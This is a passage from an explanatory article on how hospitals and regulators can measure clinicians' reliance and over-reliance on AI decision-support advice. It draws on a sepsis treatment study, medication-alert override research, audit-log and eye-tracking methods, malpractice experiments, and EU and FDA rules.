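|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76 | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Woman, 39 | More fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Man, 74 | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor |
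| Woman, 63 | More fluids, same vasopressor | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |

The AI was right for one patient in four judged by the treating clinician's decision, and for two in four judged by the majority's. Following the AI for the 63-year-old woman was therefore an error by one standard and a sound decision by the other. The researchers chose cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so these figures don't measure its general accuracy. The majority may also have been wrong, since some evidence supports giving vasopressors early, as the AI often recommended, and each majority came from only about four doctors.

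### Accepting part of a recommendation

Treatment decisions often have several defensible answers, which may be one reason researchers have studied diagnosis more. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnosis and 26 treatment. Only four of the treatment studies defined success by patient outcomes.

In the sepsis study, each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the other three with it. Their choices matched the AI's advice on both treatments 33% of the time when they couldn't see it and about 42% when they could, while agreement with the majority of senior doctors fell from 63% to 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fall is weak evidence of over-reliance, because clinicians had fully adopted the AI's plan in only six of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the majority. The method may also explain part of the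 fall, because the senior doctors' own decisions without AI defined the majority and so raised the 63%.

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the low agreement. Seven never let the AI influence a decision. Two accepted some part of its advice every time, and three either adopted a recommendation whole or dismissed it. The other 12 took some parts of the advice and left others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, these 12 agreed with it about the fluids or the vasopressor but not both. One doctor thought a recommended vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient's blood pressure did not respond.

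An evaluator who requires a full match would count that doctor as having rejected the advice, while one who accepts any match would count her as having followed it, even if she had meant to give fluids all along. The evaluator learns more by recording her plan before the advice appears and then scoring the choice of treatment, the dose and the timing separately. Weight of advice is a suitable measure for the dose. For the timing, the evaluator has to look at what she did over the following hours, because if she agreed but postponed acting, her first entry looks like a refusal.

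Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and so miss other ways in which AI helps or fails. Even a wrong diagnosis from the software could improve the outcome if it prompted a doctor to order a test or see the patient again sooner. One doctor in the sepsis study said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Participants couldn't do this in the study, so it measured a decision that some of them would not have made without more information. The paper also warns that clinicians may consider advice carefully in an experiment but find it useless on a ward, for example if it appears only after they have entered the order.

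Even so, *Over-Relying on Reliance* proposes making reliance measures more realistic, not abandoning them, and there are good reasons to keep them. A patient may have three defensible treatments and still be harmed by a fourth. If software misreads a patient's weight and recommends ten times the right dose, the hospital needs to know how often doctors would give it. Testing this does not require a single best answer. In the later sepsis experiment with 228 physicians, five experts rated every possible treatment, so the researchers could tell a slightly different plan from a poor one. Studies of patient outcomes are also essential, but they are slow, and a bad result doesn't show whether the software gave bad advice or clinicians misused good advice.

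The claim that wrong advice can prompt useful tests also needs evidence. Researchers could count the extra tests that clinicians order after wrong advice and record the results. Some tests will reveal a problem that everyone had missed, but others will find nothing and still cost money and worry the patient.

### What medication alerts reveal about hospital logs

In routine care, logs usually record the advice and whether the clinician accepted or overrode it. Hospitals have long kept such logs for medication alerts, which warn a doctor, for example, that two drugs may interact or that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors override most of these alerts. Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, override rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

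A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate. Doctors may be ignoring important warnings or sensibly dismissing useless ones. Researchers who reviewed patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For warnings about drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%.

Much of this research examined only the overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The review did not cover the roughly 9,900 accepted alerts, so it could not find cases in which a doctor abandoned an appropriate prescription because of a mistaken alert.

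Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, of which 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as not overridden. Only 28 of the 382 were appropriate for the patient. According to the log, physicians had accepted appropriate and inappropriate alerts at almost the same rate, as if they couldn't tell them apart.

The patients' records, however, showed that many physicians had removed a prescription after the alert and then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. The researchers counted these cases as overrides, which raised the number of overrides to 355. By this definition, at least 155 of the 182 acceptances in the log were overrides.

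| | Accepted according to the log | Accepted after chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient (28) | 14 (50%) | 13 (46%) |
| Alert did not suit the patient (354) | 168 (47%) | 8 (2%) |

The second column leaves out six cases in which the reviewers could not judge the physician's response. It suggests these physicians were good at dismissing useless alerts, though they also dismissed about half of the useful ones. The percentages are not typical of the hospital, because the researchers chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode and sampled nearly equal numbers of logged overrides and acceptances. Some repeat orders may have been new decisions about a patient whose condition had changed. But the comparison shows that a hospital should check what an "acceptance" in its log means before calculating anything from it.

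### When 80% of the errors are among the agreements

These alerts were nearly always wrong, so physicians overrode most of them, and reviewing the overrides at least covered most of the physicians' decisions. AI advice is right more often, and clinicians accept most of it. For example, a hospital's AI might advise on 1,000 decisions, and clinicians might accept 90% of its recommendations, including 40 of the 50 that are wrong.

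| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Clinician overrides | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A safety committee reviews the 100 disagreements, finds that clinicians were mistaken in 90 of them, and concludes that they trust the AI too little. It might then urge clinicians to follow the advice more often, although they already accept 80% of the AI's errors. The review could not have revealed this because all 40 accepted errors are among the 900 agreements, which the committee did not review.

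About 4.4% of the agreements are errors (40 of 900), so the committee would need to review a random sample of about 65 agreements to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That sample would be too small to estimate the total number of errors precisely. If it contained three errors, the true number among the 900 could be anywhere from about 9 to 117.

To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, the committee would need to review about 280 of the 900 agreements, or about 410 if it were sampling from a much longer log. With 280, it could expect to estimate that clinicians accepted roughly 22 to 58 errors across the 900. Adding the ten errors they caught, already known from the disagreements, it could estimate that clinicians accept between 69% and 85% of wrong advice. This takes 380 chart reviews in total, including those of the disagreements.

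But the reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly judged 5% of the sound agreements to be errors, they would find 43 false errors alongside 40 real ones in the full 900. Two reviewers working independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would remove many of the false errors. Reviewers should give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice or the clinician's decision, or they may defer to the same advice.

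Even a perfect review would find accepted errors and not over-reliance, because the log doesn't contain the clinicians' initial decisions.

### Looking for signs of checking

Hospitals can look for indirect evidence of how clinicians treat the advice, and the most readily available is the timing of their decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest that experts could examine decision time stamps for signs of inattention, though they caution that a single decision will rarely prove bias.

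Records of what the clinician opened are more informative. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes how researchers used such records to study alerts in primary care. The alert screen contained little more than a message and some links, so a physician who wanted to know more had to open the patient's record. The researchers recorded how long each physician spent on the alert and on that patient, and which parts of the record the physician opened in the next five minutes. Some physicians went to the patient's record, while others moved on to another alert or patient.

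This method could distinguish Dr Brandt, who rechecked the X-ray after seeing the advice, from Dr Costa, who never opened the chart. But Dr Adeyemi would look the same as Dr Costa, because he had already examined his patient and reached a decision, so he had no reason to look again. Since quick acceptance doesn't prove deference, an evaluator should also check what the clinician opened before the advice appeared, though this will miss a bedside examination or a conversation with a colleague. A delay before accepting may also be due to an interruption, such as a phone call, rather than careful thought.

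Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, 56 people with clinical training looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Half of them could open a card indicating which part of the image to check. When the AI's advice was wrong, this group switched more often between the advice and the X-ray, and spent longer on the X-ray, than the group without cards. This suggests that the cards encouraged checking. But a person can look straight at an abnormality without recognising it, so eye tracking needs to be combined with data on decisions. It is also hard to use outside a laboratory, and studies can be very small. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) included three radiologists.

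A change in agreement over several months may be a warning sign. If clinicians agree with 85% of the advice in January and 95% in June, they may have stopped checking. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, and accepting advice that is nearly always right could plausibly become one too. But the software may also have improved, or the patients may have become easier to diagnose. A rise in overrides at the Seoul hospital, from 62% in an earlier study to 93% in the later one, is similarly hard to interpret. Between the two studies, the researchers broadened their definition of an override and selected different alerts, and the hospital changed the database behind its warnings.

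Hiding the advice for some decisions gives the best evidence, because it shows how often clinicians would have agreed anyway. The software still produces its recommendation, but only the evaluator sees it. Suppose clinicians match 90% of the visible advice and 82% of the hidden advice. If the decisions with hidden advice were chosen at random, the eight-point difference is the net effect of seeing the advice. In the sepsis study, the difference was about nine points, although the cases without advice always came first.

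This comparison requires no reference standard, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. It also needs fairly few decisions. About 290 independent decisions in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between agreement rates of 90% and 82%. The comparison can't show whether the AI's influence was good or bad. Hiding useful advice may also harm patients, so a hospital would need to limit the comparison to decisions that clinicians can safely make without the software.

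### Workload, default orders and lawsuits

Clinicians may follow advice for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it, such as workload. The effect of workload depends on which response takes less effort. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes a theory that clinicians override alerts because they receive too much information and have too little time to process it. Under the passive system in Seoul, a busy physician could override an alert by doing nothing. If an AI instead fills in the order and waits for a signature, accepting its advice takes less effort than changing it. Time pressure could therefore produce a high override rate with the first system and a high agreement rate with the second.

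The setting can also affect how often clinicians follow advice. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* observed responses to 119 alerts at an English hospital. Prescribers were less likely to override reminders about preventing blood clots when the reminders appeared outside ward rounds. A hospital comparing two wards' agreement rates could therefore mistake a difference in ward-round timetables for a difference in judgement.

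Fear of being sued can also discourage disagreement. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, in which members of the public judged invented malpractice cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case, one without AI and four with it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In every version, a radiologist had missed an abnormality.

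When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality, or when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

These results give a radiologist a reason to act like Dr Dunne, who followed advice he did not believe. If she dismisses an AI's warning and is wrong, a jury may judge her more harshly than if there had been no AI. If she follows a false alarm, the usual result is an unnecessary scan. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more tests to protect themselves. But the study's participants were ordinary people reading short descriptions, not real juries hearing evidence from both sides, and the study did not measure how radiologists behave.

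A follow-up experiment found that the order of work affects blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read a brain scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's output and again after the AI flagged it. Hospitals that have radiologists read scans twice in this way could also record the first reading, which would give evaluators the initial decision that ordinary logs lack. But reading every scan twice takes time, and a radiologist who has committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

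### What regulators ask hospitals and developers to do

The current wording of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency it calls automation bias. It does not require anyone to measure how often overseers rely too much on it.

These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI-enabled medical devices, including decision-support software, count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale.

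Laux and Ruschemeier see several problems with the EU's approach. Article 14 makes the company that provides the system responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but hospitals control workload, staffing and training, which also affect the bias. Providers may try to meet this duty by just adding a warning to the instructions. It would be hard to prove in court that automation bias had occurred, partly because the correct decision may be unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce the bias, and that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research. They warn against overcorrection, since rejecting too much good advice can also cause harm.

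Current US guidance (FDA, 2026) does not exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. For other software, it recommends a plain-language description of the data and methods behind the advice, and a notice when a patient's information is missing or unusual.

The guidance says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to show that professionals can review the advice independently. This testing could include checking whether clinicians notice wrong recommendations, but the discussion of automation bias does not recommend this or set an acceptable rate of over-reliance. The recommendations are not binding and concern what the software allows a professional to do, so a developer could follow them all without finding out how often clinicians check the advice in practice.
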